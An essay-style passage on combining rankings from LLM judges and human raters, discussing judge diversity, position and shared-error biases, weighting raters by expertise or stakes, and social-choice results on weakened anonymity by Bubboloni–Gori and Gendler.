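Language models are a particularly unrepresentative pool of raters if the aim is to reproduce the range of human opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the answers of 32 models with the full distribution of human answers, not just the majority answer. Together, the models matched that distribution about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. If further models behaved like the first 32, even an unlimited number would match it no better than about four people.

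Changing which models were on the panel helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. On all four datasets and for both panel sizes, the new panels were slightly more accurate and closer to the human distribution. The removed models were among the six most accurate, but their judgments largely duplicated those of the others.

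### Expertise and stakes

Log-odds weights are easy to defend when a question has a correct answer. A patient who wants to know which drug is more likely to work has no reason to give a less accurate doctor's opinion equal weight. Giving that doctor less weight wrongs nobody, because the doctors are there to inform the decision and have no claim of their own to a particular outcome.

The argument for giving experts more weight doesn't apply to questions of value. Suppose drug A works slightly better than drug B but causes nausea. Weighting the whole ranking by expertise would give experts more say over whether the extra benefit is worth the nausea. A group that asks about effectiveness and the trade-off separately can weight the answers about effectiveness by expertise and count everyone's answers about the trade-off equally.

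Another reason to weight raters unequally is that they have different stakes in the outcome. Suppose 60 people prefer site A for a noisy factory by one unit of satisfaction each, and the 40 people who live next to site A prefer site B by five units each. A majority vote chooses A, even though the preferences for A total 60 units and those for B total 200. Weighting people by how much they stand to lose chooses B. This gives more total satisfaction and is also fairer, because it seems wrong for people whom a decision barely affects to impose it on those it affects much more.

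One objection to giving people with higher stakes more votes is that stakes are hard to measure. People who know that high stakes bring more votes will exaggerate theirs, and some harms are hard to compare even when everyone is honest. A second objection would remain even if measurement improved. An equal vote expresses that nobody's judgement about the common good is worth less than anyone else's, and a person can reasonably resent losing that status even if the outcome improves. This objection is strongest when citizens vote on laws that bind them all. It is weak when a company pays people to compare chatbot answers, and it doesn't apply when the raters are programs.

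A town can account for residents' different stakes without weighting their votes. It can limit the vote to residents who live near the proposed sites, or promise compensation before the vote. Both still involve a judgement about who is affected, but every vote cast counts equally.

### Judges that favour some options

Neutrality between options can fail similarly. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, showing it the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, each read from left to right, produces a cycle. If the last pair is shown as A–C instead, the same judge produces the ranking ABC. Neither result contains any information about the answers, and adding nine judges with the same habit would produce unanimous agreement without adding any.

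Averaging over both orders makes every margin zero in this extreme case. With a milder bias, it leaves the judge's real preference in place. When comparing pairs of responses, all nine of Kohli's judges still leaned towards the first one, although the instructions told them not to. Kohli randomized the order, which removes this position bias on average, but only if there are enough comparisons.

A model used as a judge can also favour answers that repeat its own mistakes. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had given the same one. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most of all those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the test measured the effect of shared errors,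 not any separate bias towards the judge's own writing style.

The choice of judges helps here, but reversing the order doesn't. Suppose models A, B and C judge each other's work. The correct ranking is ABC, and each model follows it except that it puts itself first. The three rankings are then ABC, BAC and CAB, and the majority ranking is still ABC. If a second judge from B's company that also favours B replaces C, the rankings become ABC, BAC and BAC, and B wins.

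If each model instead does not judge comparisons that include its own work, every remaining judgement in the first panel is correct. But the result then depends on who gave which ranking, so protecting neutrality requires giving up anonymity. When the judges are also candidates, neutrality and anonymity are reasonable only as a joint condition, in which renaming a model as a judge also renames it as an option.

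### Weaker forms of anonymity

Social choice theorists have studied rules that treat some raters alike without treating all of them alike. Bubboloni and Gori divide the raters into subcommittees with $b_1, \dots, b_s$ members and the options into classes with $c_1, \dots, c_t$ members. A rule has to treat raters within a subcommittee alike and options within a class alike. It also has to return a strict ranking and respect majorities in the following sense. For each profile, take the lowest threshold above one half at which the majority preferences form no cycle. The ranking must then agree with every preference that has at least that much support. Such a rule exists exactly when

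$$\gcd\big(b_1, \dots, b_s, \; \text{lcm}(c_1!, \dots, c_t!)\big) = 1.$$

With six raters and three options, the condition works out like this:

| Subcommittees | Classes of options | Does a rule exist? |
|---|---|---|
| One of 6 | A, B and C together | No |
| 3 and 3 | A, B and C together | No |
| 3 and 3 | A and B together, C separate | Yes |
| 5 and 1 | A, B and C together | Yes |

In the second row, each subcommittee can form a triplet, which leaves the three options interchangeable. In the third row, only A and B need equal treatment. They can be interchangeable only in a profile where each subcommittee has an even number of raters, but here each has three. The last row is the committee with a president. If at least one class contains two or more options, the same condition guarantees that the rule can also have reversal symmetry.

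These rules depart from equality only a little. If the simple majority preferences form no cycle, the ranking has to follow them, so not even the president can overrule a majority. With log-odds weights, a doctor who is right 80% of the time can do so. Bubboloni and Gori's theorem is therefore useful to a group that wants to break ties, but not to one that wants its experts to count for more.

Gendler (2024), in *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs*, weakens anonymity differently, and considers only profiles made up of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. *Transitive anonymity* requires that, for any two raters, some permutation of all the raters puts the first in the second's place and leaves the result unchanged. This allows a bloc to have a privileged position, though no individual does. The standard example is an election with constituencies of equal size, where voters concentrated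 in one constituency may have more influence than the same number spread over several.

Maskin's theorem, which singles out the Borda count, assumes full anonymity. Gendler studies these cyclic profiles assuming only transitive anonymity, while keeping neutrality and Maskin's weakened independence condition. When the number of raters is a multiple of three, the Borda count is still the only rule that meets these conditions and respects unanimous preferences. For any other large enough number of raters, other rules also do.

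Maskin's proof suggests why divisibility by three matters, since it relies on A and B tying when exactly a third of the raters have the ranking BCA. If the number of raters isn't divisible by three, this can't happen, so other rules can differ from Borda close to where the tie would be. But except in profiles as close to a Borda tie as possible, any such rule must agree with Borda at least 96% of the time, and Gendler conjectures that it always agrees.

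The other conditions are so demanding that a method based on constituencies can fail them. Suppose nine raters form three constituencies, one unanimously ranking the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. If the group decides each pair by a majority of constituencies, it gets a cycle. This method therefore doesn't always produce a ranking, so Gendler's theorem excludes it.

Gendler notes that a weighted Borda count, in which each rater's points are multiplied by a personal weight, still satisfies neutrality and the weakened independence condition, even if one rater has all the weight. How much of Maskin's result holds therefore depends on how equally we treat raters. Transitive anonymity nearly preserves it, but without any form of anonymity, the other conditions don't even exclude a dictator. A triplet cancels under a weighted Borda count only if its three raters have the same weight.

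### Who sets the weights?

The main objection to weighting raters is that it moves power from them to whoever sets the weights. Even a small adjustment can change the result. Suppose everyone in Profile One is right 60% of the time, and an administrator raises the assessed accuracy of the two CAB raters to 74%. Each of them now counts as much as 2.6 of the others, and the weighted Kemeny ranking changes from ABC to CAB, although seven of the nine raters prefer B to C. At 73% the ranking would still be ABC, and an outsider could hardly tell whether the extra percentage point came from evidence or from a wish to see C win.

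Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on a small set of trusted examples before applying it to new data. Fixing the method before anyone votes prevents an administrator from adjusting weights after seeing the results. The administrator could still choose test questions on which their favourite raters do well, so the questions need to be public too.

Another is to let the raters assess each other. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), members of a group score one another's competence on questions with one right answer, and the scores become voting weights. A judge with accuracy $p_j$ perceives an expert with accuracy $p_e$ as being right with probability

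$$p_j p_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e).$$

A 60% judge would rate an 80% expert at 56% and a 60% expert at 52%. Both ratings are far too low, but the resulting log-odds weights have a ratio of 3.0, close to the correct 3.4. So even mediocre judges can identify who deserves more weight. However, the formula is the chance that judge and expert agree, as in the Dawid–Skene example, and it also assumes independence. A bloc whose members share their mistakes would rate itself highly and could dominate the group's decisions.

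A third reply is that equal weights don't remove this power, because whoever chooses the raters gives everyone else a weight of zero, and running one model three times triples its vote. This is correct, so the make-up of the pool deserves as much scrutiny as any set of weights. Equal weights still have the advantage that anyone can check them by counting.

How much discretion to allow in treating raters differently depends on how much it improves the results. Kohli's nine judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time, so their log-odds weights differed by a factor of only 1.6, and weighting them by accuracy gained almost nothing. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that picks between plain majority voting and more specialized methods, and it picked majority voting on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy.
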